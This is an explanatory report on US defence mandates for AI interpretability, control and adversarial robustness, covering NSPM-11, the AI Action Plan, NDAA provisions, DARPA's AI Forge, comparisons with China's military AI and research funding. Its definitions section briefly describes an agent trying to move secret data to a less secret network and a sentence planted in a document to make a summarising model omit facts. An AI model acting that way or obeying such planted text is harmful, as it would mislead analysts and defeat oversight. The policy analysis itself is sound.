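# Government mandates for AI control, interpretability and adversarial robustness in defence policy

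## What the mandates require and what legal force they have

Armed forces are adopting AI models whose behaviour even the companies that build them cannot fully explain or predict. Since 2025 the United States has responded with a series of mandates, meaning instructions from a legislature or an executive that a government body must carry out. Some concern how the Defense Department buys and tests AI, while others commission research to make the models easier to understand, correct and defend. Their legal force depends on the type of document that contains them, from a policy plan that carries no penalty to an act of Congress.

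The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), says that technologists understand large language models in general terms but often cannot tell why a model gave a particular answer. This makes a model's next answer hard to predict, and an unpredictable system is hard to use where lives are at stake. The White House expected research to let the armed forces use AI more, and elsewhere in the plan it named slow adoption, rather than a shortage of good models, as the likelier bottleneck. The later mandates also pursue both speed and assurance, which sometimes conflict.

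### The three research aims

The plan called for research on interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, gives the most detailed official account of these terms in *AI Forge* (2026), its guide for university teams.

Interpretability methods make the behaviour and inner workings of an AI system understandable to people. Suppose an image model marks a truck in a satellite photograph as a missile launcher. An interpretability tool would show the analyst whether the model responded to the launch tube or only to the kind of forest clearing where launchers stood in its training pictures. DARPA considers most current methods too weak for this, because they show that a feature mattered but not which internal mechanism caused the decision or how that mechanism will behave under stress.

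AI control means techniques that keep an AI system acting as people intend and let them correct or stop it. In one of DARPA's examples, an agent, a program that plans and acts by itself, works across networks with different levels of secrecy. A control measure would stop the agent from moving secret data to a less secret network, even if it tried to. Many AI safety researchers use the phrase more narrowly, for safeguards that hold even if the model is working against its operators. DARPA includes that sense, since it asks for containment that assumes the agent is untrustworthy, but it also counts setting goals and training the model as control.

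Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working as intended while someone deliberately attacks it. An enemy might plant a sentence in a captured document telling any AI model that summarises the document to leave out a certain unit's movements. A robust model would treat the sentence as part of the text and report the movements anyway. DARPA has since widened its programme. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, a portal page for AI Forge applicants, includes restoring secure operations after a successful attack among the challenges for the second research cycle. It also adds a fourth theme, AI assurance, which is evidence that justifies continued trust in a system for a particular mission.

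### The documents in order of date

- October 2024: President Biden issues National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), on AI in national security.
- 23 July 2025: the White House publishes the AI Action Plan.
- December 2025: the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, the yearly defence policy law, takes effect as Public Law 119-60.
- 1 June 2026: DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of basic research, open the AI Forge programme.
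- 5 June 2026: President Trump signs National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) and rescinds NSM-25.
- 8 December 2026: the House and the Senate each release text of the NDAA for fiscal year 2027.

The last item was still a bill on that date. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) presented its text as negotiated language, based on its own June bill and the one the House passed on 22 July. The House printed the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) with the bill number left blank. The two versions still differed, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). Neither text is binding until both chambers pass the same version and the President signs it, or Congress overrides a veto.

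According to the government's public summary, *America's AI Action Plan*, the plan has three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The research aims and military adoption fall under innovation, and high-security data centres for the military and intelligence agencies fall under infrastructure.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) has four pillars. Adoption means getting the newest models to military and intelligence staff quickly. Adaptation means fitting commercial and open-source models to their tasks. Assurance covers testing, security and control, and accountability covers lawful use and the responsibility of commanders. The memorandum then assigns tasks to named officials, most with deadlines of 90 or 120 days, followed by a list of definitions and a short set of legal limits.

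NSPM-11 replaced NSM-25. According to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, NSM-25 required the government to test AI models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for autonomy, and required agencies to prioritise research on safety, security, robustness and trustworthiness. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) presents the change as a move from putting governance first to putting speed of adoption first. The wording partly supports this. The old memorandum's full title, as given in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, ends with "Fostering the Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence", while the word "safety" does not appear in NSPM-11. The contrast can be overstated, though, because NSPM-11's assurance pillar is an unqualified obligation that applies to every AI technology the national security agencies adopt.

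Some official names have also changed. Since September 2025 the Defense Department has used "Department of War" as a secondary title. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence", or SI, the government's preferred term for AI, according to Compton (2026), *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing body named in the plan and AI Forge, now appears on the website of its parent institute, NIST, as the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Executive orders cannot amend statutes, so the legal terms have not changed. The House's new bill still uses "Department of Defense", and NSPM-11 takes its definition of AI from the US Code.

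### How NSPM-11 defines its terms

The assurance pillar requires that AI technologies be "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The White House defines each adjective's noun:

| Term | Meaning in NSPM-11 |
|---|---|
| Reliability | Ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions |
| Robustness | Ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions |
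| Steerability | Ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives |
| Controllability | Ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed |

The entry for reliability omits part of the usual engineering definition, the requirement to perform over a given time interval. NIST, the US standards institute, includes that requirement in its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework. The interval matters a good deal for agents. According to DARPA, some of the most consequential failures emerge only after many steps and interactions, and a test of single answers would miss them.

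The gap is wider for robustness. Researchers distinguish a model's ability to cope with unfamiliar conditions, such as a new sensor or heavy snow, from its ability to withstand an opponent who searches for the most damaging input. The White House definition fits the first and doesn't mention an opponent. An agency could find that a model performs steadily across a range of bad conditions and still learn little about how it handles an attack. NSPM-11 addresses attackers under two other terms, "AI security" and "AI incident response", so a tester who wants to cover adversarial robustness has to combine several definitions.

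In technical work, "steering" often means a specific intervention, such as changing a model's internal activations while it runs. The memorandum uses "steerability" more broadly and doesn't specify whose objectives count. DARPA asks for more in "verifiable steerability": a model that recognises the limits of its competence, stops to ask for guidance when the stakes are high, and comes with tests that prove it does so.

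The White House defines controllability as watching and correcting. DARPA's AI control also includes preventing unintended acts, since correction may come too late to help after a weapon release or a leak of secret files.

The word "interpretability" does not appear in NSPM-11. Interpretability has official backing as a research aim through the AI Action Plan and AI Forge, but the memorandum does not require a system to be interpretable before the military uses it. One could argue that steerability depends on some view of a model's insides, since it concerns "internal" behaviour, but no agency has to accept that argument.

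A more awkward problem with the assurance pillar is that agencies must assure a property that the government's own research programme treats as unsolved. DARPA's guide to that programme, which opened four days before the President signed NSPM-11, admits that current control mechanisms "do not scale effectively with model complexity or deployment diversity". The memorandum's words "designed to be" may soften the duty, because an agency could try to meet it by documenting what the designers intended. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum uses stronger wording, under which systems in the field "are" robust, steerable and controllable, but officials answer to the weaker text of the memorandum.

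### The ladder of legal force

The relevant entries in the AI Action Plan appear under the heading "Recommended Policy Actions", and an agency that ignores one breaks no law. Such a plan can still influence agencies that want to act, or whose leaders the President can dismiss. In the clearest case, DARPA quotes the plan's sentence about a research programme as the basis for its own programme, AI Forge.

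A presidential memorandum is an order to the executive branch, and NSPM-11 uses "shall" for its main requirements. Under its last section, agencies must carry it out within existing law and with whatever money Congress provides, and outside parties gain no rights they can enforce in court. A soldier injured by a faulty system therefore cannot sue under the memorandum, and neither can a supplier that loses business because of it. Oversight falls mostly to the President's own staff, who receive several of the strategies and test methods for review. A president can also revoke the order at any time. NSM-25 and its associated guidance were revoked in a single sentence after about nineteen months.

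A statute survives a change of president, and only Congress can repeal it. The Congressional Research Service, in *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), lists AI duties that are now in statute, among them a security policy for all military AI and a team to set standards for assessing models. Congress enforces such duties mainly by requiring reports, holding hearings and controlling funds. Section 1509 of the same act, for instance, restricts funds for a project to link the services' command networks until the Secretary of Defense delivers a framework for guiding investment and measuring progress. The Congressional Research Service describes no comparable hold on funds for the AI duties, so they are binding but delay has no automatic consequence. The statutory ban on AI from China and three other countries also allows the Secretary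 to grant waivers case by case.

A department directive turns policy into rules for the people who run programmes and command units, who may never read a presidential memorandum. It does not apply to software companies. The best-known one in this area is Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. The Secretary can rewrite it without asking Congress, provided the new version stays within the law, and NSPM-11 required an update within 90 days, by 3 September 2026.

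To hold a company to these requirements, the government needs a contract, whose terms it can enforce and which it can end if the company breaks them. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, predicts that NSPM-11's four pillars will probably become contract requirements. A contract sets a price for meeting a general requirement such as "controllable" and establishes who is in breach if it isn't met. The dispute between the Defense Department and the AI developer Anthropic was over contract terms.

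All of these duties depend on appropriations, the acts through which Congress releases money, because an NDAA authorises spending but does not supply it. For fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $1.07 trillion, but in early December the department was still running on stopgap funding due to end on 11 December. The House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), dated 8 December, would extend the stopgap until 19 March 2027. It includes full-year money for military construction but not for the main defence budget. Stopgap laws usually hold spending near the previous year's rate and bar the Defense Department from starting new programmes, so a mandate that needs a new budget line may have to wait. The Senate Appropriations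 Committee notes that the US military ran on such funding for all of fiscal year 2025, the first time in its history that it had done so for a full year.

### Three instructions and who carries them out

Three instructions in the AI Action Plan matter most for defence, and they have climbed this ladder to different heights.

Under the AI Action Plan, the Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, should regularly assess how far the United States, its competitors and its adversaries have adopted AI in their national security establishments, and adjust their own adoption efforts to the findings. The plan calls these studies "net assessments". A net assessment compares two rivals' strengths and weaknesses and examines how they interact, instead of counting one side's assets. NSPM-11 does not order such a comparison.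 Its closest provision requires the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI, which would cover only the foreign side of the comparison.

The research instruction has advanced further. The plan put DARPA in charge of a programme on interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness, with CAISI and NSF as partners. That programme is AI Forge, to which DARPA brings military problems, NSF its ties to universities, and CAISI its experience of testing commercial models. In NSPM-11, the President also ordered every national security agency to prioritise research on reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability. The order is again "subject to the availability of appropriations" and does not set an amount for any agency to spend.

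The instruction on computing power asks the Defense Department to reach agreements with cloud providers and other operators that would give it priority access over other customers in a national emergency. NSPM-11 also covers computing, but it calls for a roadmap for adequate access and new secure facilities and does not create a right to priority. Unless another law already lets the government claim priority, the department can get it only through contracts that the companies agree to sign.

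## Comparing military AI adoption with that of rivals

The AI Action Plan, as AGORA reproduces it, instructs the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to "regularly update" their joint assessments of the "comparative level of adoption of AI tools" and to work out an approach for "continuous adaptation" of their own programmes.

The White House set no interval for the updates, named no rival countries and did not define "adoption" or "AI tools". It also called the product a "net assessment", which normally involves much more than a comparison of adoption levels. An analyst could meet the first half of the instruction with a table of user numbers, but would have to explain why the numbers matter to meet the second half.

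NSPM-11 requires intelligence on foreign AI but does not require a matching assessment of US adoption. The intelligence work ordered in section 4(e) covers chips, data centres, applications and government policy, and the Secretary of State must plan how to share the findings with allies. Neither task has a deadline. On one reading, the order covers only foreign AI that threatens the United States. Agencies that followed this reading strictly would collect evidence of rivals' successes but miss their failed trials, which pose no threat.

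The only gap NSPM-11 orders agencies to close is domestic, between the AI models the American public can use and those national security staff can use. Agencies had until 3 October 2026 to revise their purchasing procedures for this purpose.

### The AI Futures Steering Committee

The US Congress, in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), told the Secretary of Defense to set up a committee by 1 April 2026. The committee could do some of the work of comparing US military AI adoption with that of rivals. Its two chairs are the Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs (the second-highest US military officer). The other members include the second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau, four under secretaries, and the department's chief digital and AI officer.

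Most of the committee's work concerns AI more advanced than anything that exists today. It must forecast which technologies could lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), study how advanced AI would affect commanders, and write a strategy that covers human override, resources and measurable goals. It must also assess how adversaries' technology, operations and doctrine may change, and develop defences against their use of advanced AI. Kraus (2026) points out in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that the statute does not define AGI, although an earlier version of the bill described it as AI that could match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks.

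The committee looks mainly at the future, while the AI Action Plan concerns current adoption. The Director of National Intelligence also has no seat on the committee. The committee must meet at least once every three months. The Deputy Secretary must report its findings to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The committee dissolves on 31 December 2027.

Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, warn that its busy members may hand the work to subordinates, who could write a report that satisfies Congress while putting off the harder disagreements. They calculate that the committee might meet only three or four times before the report is due. As of 30 June 2026, they knew of no public document showing that the committee had met or that it existed. The department doesn't have to announce the committee's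 creation or its meetings, so the lack of a public document doesn't prove that it missed a deadline.

In a letter of 3 March 2026, which his office published as *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), Senator Jim Banks asked for a staff briefing within 60 days. He also suggested questions that come closer to a real comparison than the statute does. They include how large the gap is between the best American and Chinese models, what the department would need in order to estimate it more precisely, and whether the United States could detect an AI project in a secret data centre.

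### Counting American adoption

An analyst comparing two armed forces can measure how many people use AI tools, how many AI systems units have in service, how soon after release a model enters military use, how much computing power is available, and how much training staff receive. The analyst must define each of these measures first, as the American figures show.

GenAI.mil, the Defense Department's portal to commercial AI models, has been open to service members, civilian staff and contractors since December 2025. The department had roughly 80,000 users of generative AI at the start of the second Trump administration. James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense, said in September 2026 that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, and that about 500,000 of them seemed to use generative AI nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a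 million ‘power users’*).

Other reports give very different numbers. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) had already reported 1.5 million daily users in June. Two days after Mazol spoke, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) published a senior official's figure that exceeds Mazol's total for everyone who had ever used the platform. Perhaps Mazol's number was old, or the other official was counting accounts instead of people. The share of the department that has adopted generative AI is one sixth, a little over half, or two thirds, depending on which figure an analyst uses.

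A user count also gives a clerk who drafts emails the same weight as an officer who selects targets. More than 100,000 people use the Maven Smart System, which helps commanders combine intelligence and make decisions, according to another article by Harper from the same week. That is about 6% of the GenAI.mil total, but Maven is much closer to combat. A count of fielded systems doesn't reflect how many people use each one, so it gives a tool that one unit is trying out the same weight as Maven.

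The length of the military's delay in adopting AI depends on the starting point. Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that the department approved ChatGPT for unclassified work on 31 August 2026, after months of security testing. This was about 45 months after the public gained access in late 2022. Measured from the release of the latest model, the delay is far shorter. It also differs between networks. Mazol described frontier models on the secret and top secret networks as still planned.

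Computing power is hard to count because the military shares much of it with other customers. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, told the same conference as Mazol that "We don't have the capacity" and called for smaller models suited to particular jobs. As for training, Collins (2026) describes a GenAI.mil task force that places technical experts in operational units, and NSPM-11 orders a national security AI curriculum. Course attendance is easy to record, but testing whether staff officers can spot a bad answer would be a better measure of training.

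### What documents reveal about China's military

Outside analysts study China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), mostly through documents. Some of the best data come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. For *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 notices in which the PLA announced the winners of AI-related contracts between January 2023 and December 2024. They found the notices with keyword searches and language models, used the models to extract the winners and prices, and checked a subset by hand.

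Contracts went to 1,560 organisations. The 2,090 notices that stated a price totalled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. China's military budget is several hundred billion dollars a year, so these notices cover a tiny part of it. McFaul and colleagues looked more closely at the 338 organisations that won two or more contracts. Nearly three quarters were companies that reported no state ownership, and these won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned firms or research institutions. Established defence suppliers still took 11 of the top 15 places.

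The evidence for growth is weaker. The PLA published 1,039 notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024. McFaul and colleagues call this a rise of 16%, though their totals give about 20%. This is the only comparison between years that the data allow, because contracts are missing from the first four months of 2023. An earlier CSET study found 343 AI contracts among more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020. The newer dataset has about eight times as many, but the two counts are not directly comparable because the older study covered one year instead of two and included purchases by state-owned defence companies as well as the PLA.

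Requests for bids describe the purpose of a purchase in more detail than award notices do. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the same two years. A language model translated them, and the researchers read a large subset themselves. PLA units wanted tools to detect American ships and submarines, counter US satellites and produce deepfakes. One request was for software that could control more than 80 airborne systems at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most budgets were small and delivery times short, often three to six months, which suggests that the units were experimenting. None of the requests was for a major weapon system. The researchers did not count requests by task because many were vague or covered several tasks.

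A procurement request shows only what a unit wanted, and a contract award shows that it found a supplier. Neither proves that soldiers use the product. Research papers are even weaker evidence of use. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models to train Chinese models (*Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, AsiaOne, 2026).

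Exercises are better evidence of use than purchases. According to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), two committees of the US House of Representatives found that the PLA uses the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen in cyber training. However, some of their evidence comes from procurement records for servers able to run such models.

The evidence on computing power is also mixed. Probasco and colleagues found signs that the PLA wants advanced US-designed chips, and McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on such documents to argue for tighter export limits. Reuters found demand for Huawei's Chinese chips among PLA affiliates. This evidence supports the view that the PLA is buying and testing AI widely, but it provides no figure comparable to GenAI.mil's 1.7 million.

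### From counts to a judgement

A net assessment has to start from a particular mission, such as finding ships in a strait, because a side can be ahead in one mission and behind in another. Analysts list the AI tools that affect the mission, count them on both sides under one definition, and give a range where the evidence is poor. Next they work out, often in a war game, how each side would use its tools and how the other would respond. Finally, they judge which side would do better under which conditions and state how confident they are. To satisfy the AI Action Plan, they would also have to identify which change to American programmes would help most.

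Which country leads in military AI adoption can depend on what is counted. Suppose Country A has 600,000 users of AI assistants and 20 fielded AI systems, while Country B has 100,000 users and 60 fielded systems. A leads six to one on users, B leads three to one on systems, and there is no sensible way to average the two ratios.

Suppose the mission is to strike enemy ships. Without AI, both countries need three hours to find a ship and six to plan and approve the strike, nine hours in all. A's assistants cut the planning and approval to four hours. B's fielded systems, mostly ship detectors, cut the search to one hour. Both countries now need seven hours. However, A's assistants run in distant data centres, and B can jam the connection to them. B's detectors learned from pictures of ordinary ships, and A can use decoys against them. In the table, a successful attack on a country's AI removes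 all the time it saved.

| What happens | A's time | B's time |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides' AI works | 7 hours | 7 hours |
| B jams A's connection | 9 hours | 7 hours |
| A's decoys fool B's detectors | 7 hours | 9 hours |
| Both attacks succeed | 9 hours | 9 hours |

Another 100,000 users would extend A's lead on that measure to seven to one but change nothing in the table. A would gain more from assistants that run on local computers when the connection fails, or from better decoys. If A compared only adoption levels, it would see a reason to field more systems, where it is behind, and might miss both options.

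### How the comparison can mislead

Secrecy makes the data incomplete and hard to check. CSET's collections contain no classified documents, so they probably leave out the most sensitive programmes. The requests that Probasco and colleagues read are no longer online, and the researchers omitted citations to individual documents because of their sensitivity, though they invite readers to ask about sources. Reuters could not verify all the military tenders collected by the Jamestown Foundation, a US research group, according to the account that BusinessWorld carried. If the PLA publishes fewer notices next year, a count of them will show falling adoption even if purchases rise. The PLA could also publish misleading notices.

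American intelligence agencies have other sources, but outsiders cannot easily check conclusions based on them. Congress requires a public version of the steering committee's report, but the White House did not ask for one of the joint assessments.

Analysts also tend to assume that a rival wants what they would want in its place, an error known as mirror-imaging. The Defense Department has tried to put an AI assistant on every desk. According to Probasco and colleagues, the PLA values AI decision aids partly because it sees weaknesses in its own officer corps. Such tools might bring a weak staff up to standard or leave weak officers dependent on advice they cannot judge, and counting the tools will not show which has happened.

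The opposite error is to assume that a rival has no scruples or doubts. In NSPM-11, the White House asserts that competitors use AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". Yet in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) reports that the PLA's own newspaper has insisted for years that AI cannot replace commanders, though Lim doubts that the PLA can keep this promise. Analysts should investigate both views, along with China's rules on controllable AI, before taking either as a premise.

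Officials can also mistake adoption for advantage. In the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tells senators that if US forces are better than any adversary at applying AI, "it's going to give us an advantage". That is plausible, but using AI better is different from using it more. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that the office overseeing responsible use of AI in the US military had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). User numbers don't measure this kind of oversight, and would grow just as fast if all ten posts were empty. Extra use can also do harm if it takes scarce computing power from more important tasks, a concern close to Stanley's.

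The Defense Department also has a stake in the answer, because it directs the comparison and would receive much of the money for closing any gap. Representative Harrigan's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (June 2026) proposed a permanent team to write classified assessments of adversaries' military AI at least once a year. The team would have helped with continuity, which the temporary steering committee lacks. But the amendment placed it under the chief digital and AI officer, whose office also promotes GenAI.mil. That office has reason to report high adoption figures for the United States when it wants credit and for China when it wants a larger budget.

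In two famous Cold War cases, Americans feared a Soviet arms lead that did not exist. At a Moscow air display in 1955, the Soviet Union appears to have flown the same heavy bombers past the spectators more than once. US Air Force intelligence projected a fleet of many hundreds within a few years, and Congress added money for American bombers. Photographs from U-2 spy planes, which began flying over the Soviet Union in 1956, revealed far fewer. After the launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American analysts predicted that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the "missile gap". In September 1961, using satellite photographs, the intelligence agencies put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers, fewer than the United States had. The Air Force, which operated the bombers and most of the long-range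 missiles, had generally given higher estimates than the Army and Navy.

Aerial and satellite photographs could correct American overestimates of Soviet bombers and missiles during the Cold War because bombers and launch sites are large and stand in the open. A satellite can also photograph a data centre, but the picture will not show whether an army uses the computers inside or what it uses them for. A mistaken belief that a rival is ahead in military AI could therefore last longer than the belief in a missile gap did.

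### Why measure at all

Supporters of the mandate can draw the opposite lesson from the same history, because the estimates were wrong when evidence was scarce and better evidence corrected them. Poor evidence can also make a rival look weaker than it is. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month. Banks wrote in the March letter that the Chinese company DeepSeek "caught much of our national security community by surprise" in 2025. Officials will also cite Chinese progress in budget hearings whether or not anyone has measured it.

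This is a strong argument for collecting evidence and a weaker one for letting each new estimate redirect American programmes, as "continuous adaptation" might. The public data on China can show what the PLA is trying to buy, which is enough to guide research on decoys or on protecting satellites, but not which side is ahead. Estimates would be less likely to be self-serving if analysts with no adoption programme to defend wrote the Chinese half of the comparison. They should also print dissenting figures next to the main one. The Cold War estimates did this, so historians can see how far the Air Force's view differed from those of the other services.

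## How the research is commissioned and paid for

The research instruction has led to a working programme with a list of problems, a website and well over a hundred interested universities, but the size of its budget is much less clear.

### From recommendation to programme

The AI Action Plan, in AGORA's copy, lists three actions for the research aims but doesn't specify funding for any of them. The first is the programme that became AI Forge. The second is to prioritise interpretability, control and robustness in a new National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan, which the White House science office was to write to guide federal research spending. The third is a series of hackathons at which academics would test AI systems for transparency, control and security flaws.

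It is unclear whether the strategic plan has adopted these priorities. The 2023 edition already listed the safety and security of AI systems among its nine strategies. Neither NSPM-11 nor DARPA's guide for university teams, both from June 2026, mentions a newer edition. DARPA traces AI Forge's priorities directly to the AI Action Plan.

Section 5(d) of NSPM-11 turned the recommendation into an order to prioritise such research, but the White House named no lead agency and set no deadline. The memorandum's next two paragraphs, on security practices and test methods, include both. "Prioritise" is also a relative term, so an agency could move a control project to the top of its research list, cut the budget for the whole list, and still claim to have complied. An auditor would need to know what the agency spent on such work before June 2026, but the President did not ask for that figure.

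Defense Department officials also have conflicting guidance. Basumallik and colleagues quote a strategy memo of 9 January in which Hegseth wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The President's order is later and ranks higher, but it doesn't specify how to divide a fixed budget between buying models and studying how to control them.

### How AI Forge works

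DARPA first asked the future users and suppliers what they needed. At a workshop in January 2026, eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies agreed on the problems that became AI Forge's fifteen research challenges, five for each aim. In its guide, DARPA does not name the companies or mention universities among the participants, although universities will do the research.

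The workshop made it more likely that the research will address problems the agencies have. It also let the companies help choose the problems on which the government may later judge their products. DARPA advertises this as a benefit, telling AI companies on its programme page that joining will let them "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future systems.

DARPA brought universities into the process on 1 June 2026 with a *Request for Information* (2026), which gave them three weeks to describe their expertise and asked whether they had ever signed a government subcontract within 30 days. Each university could send one response, and nearly 130 did. Matthew Marge, the programme manager, set out the next steps in a letter reproduced in *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers. Universities would submit short proposals,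 and selected teams would present theirs at a "Pitch Day".

The money goes to "Project Ventures", research projects led by a university and lasting up to a year. According to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a project passes through these steps:

1. Riverside Research, the nonprofit that administers the forum of universities, companies and agencies, sends out a call for proposals.
2. A university submits one proposal of up to five pages on one challenge.
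3. A Governing Council decides which teams may pitch and, after the pitches, which ones win.
4. Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each winning university.
5. The team works for 12 months and demonstrates its results to the council.

DARPA originally expected projects to cost from $750,000 to $3 million or more, with several awards a year. The first round capped each project at $1.5 million, including labour and overheads, which might pay for a team of about ten for a year. The cap excludes computing, which has no fixed limit. Teams estimate how much cloud computing or how many model credits they need.

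Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead a project. Foreign researchers without permanent residency need government approval to work on one, which is a constraint in a field that recruits many of its doctoral students abroad. National laboratories cannot take part. DARPA wants teams to release their results under permissive open-source licences, which let any American AI company or foreign laboratory use the work.

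DARPA has promised to revise the challenges every six months, because AI changes faster than the usual research programme. The first revision replaced the original fifteen challenges with nine, according to GovSignals. A year-long project will therefore still be running when the list changes, and its team may finish work on a problem that the agencies have since redefined. Frequent revision suits work on attacks, where last year's method may already be obsolete, better than it suits basic theory, where a doctorate alone takes about five years.

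In late August 2026, GovSignals counted 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes. Its home page for the programme lists the first round as closed. DARPA does not appear to have announced any winners by early December, though subcontract negotiations could explain this. Even if some teams started work in the autumn, they would not demonstrate full results until the autumn of 2027, more than two years after the AI Action Plan.

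### How much money is involved

DARPA's public documents on AI Forge give the size of a project but no total budget. Each university could lead only one project in the first round, so if all 129 institutions had applied and won the maximum of $1.5 million, the awards would have totalled $193.5 million, excluding computing costs. "Several" awards a year suggests a far smaller sum, since even ten projects would come to at most $15 million.

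The Defense Department spends on a different scale when it buys AI. In July 2025 it awarded four leading American developers contracts worth up to $200 million each to speed up its adoption of AI, according to Mondaq's *AI Implications in Senate and House Committees Versions of FY 2026 NDAA*. For fiscal year 2027 it requested $4.2 billion for its own computing infrastructure, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request*. Its total request for research, development, test and evaluation was $343.7 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026).

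| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| One AI Forge project in the first round, without computing | up to $1.5 million |
| Ten such projects | up to $15 million |
| One of the four developer contracts of July 2025 | up to $200 million |
| Military AI infrastructure, request for 2027 | $4.2 billion |
| All defence research, development and testing, request for 2027 | $343.7 billion |

Ten projects would cost about one dollar in every 23,000 of the research request. This comparison understates the effort, because other DARPA programmes and the services' own laboratories also study these problems, and because hardware costs more than a team of academics. The department may also spend less than the contract ceilings allow. Still, a single ceiling exceeds the total AI Forge could have awarded if every listed institution had won the maximum.

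The comparison with companies is weaker because they don't publish what they spend on interpretability, control or robustness. Large technology companies invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year in data centres, but very little of that serves these aims. One public figure is the AI Safety Fund's initial funding of a little over $10 million, about the price of seven AI Forge projects. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the fund with philanthropists in 2023 to support outside researchers. The companies surely spend much more on their own teams.

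### Money that Congress has allowed but not provided

Congress created a second possible channel in the defence policy law for 2026. Section 224, which AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 224 ("National Security and Defense Artificial Intelligence Institute")* (2025) reproduces in full, allows but does not require the Secretary of Defense to establish one or more AI institutes at American universities. A host must already do research for the Defense Department or be a senior military college, one of a few institutions that combine a degree with military training. The Secretary would choose hosts by competition and support them for five years, with one possible renewal.

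Section 224 uses the word "may", so the Secretary can lawfully do nothing. Its main sponsor, Senator Cornyn, described it more firmly in the headline of *Pres. Trump Signs Cornyn Bill to Advance Defense Innovation & Artificial Intelligence* (2025), saying that the law "will establish" an institute.

An institute would also not have to work on the three research aims. Congress asked only for a focus on a "cross-cutting challenge or foundational science" for AI in defence. An institute could spend its money on data sets, places to test AI systems, access to computing, or training. *AI National Security Institute*, Texas A&M University's proposal to host the institute, offers work on intelligence analysis, autonomous vehicles and biodefence. Some of this work would involve reliability, but the main goal is to get AI into use.

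Section 224 does not specify an amount. NSF's civilian AI institutes, which have typically received up to $20 million each over five years, give an idea of the scale. A defence institute of that size would cost about $4 million a year, less than three AI Forge projects at the first-round cap. The civilian institutes also show that permission to fund institutes can lead to actual funding. Senator Cornyn notes that Congress authorised $500 million for AI institutes during the first Trump administration, and NSF and its partners went on to fund more than two dozen.

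It is unclear whether the 2027 bills contain matching money for AI Forge or for a section 224 institute. In their account of the committee drafts, Basumallik and colleagues highlight provisions on autonomous weapons, procurement and adversaries' AI. Even a generous research provision in a defence policy law would only authorise spending, not appropriate the money.

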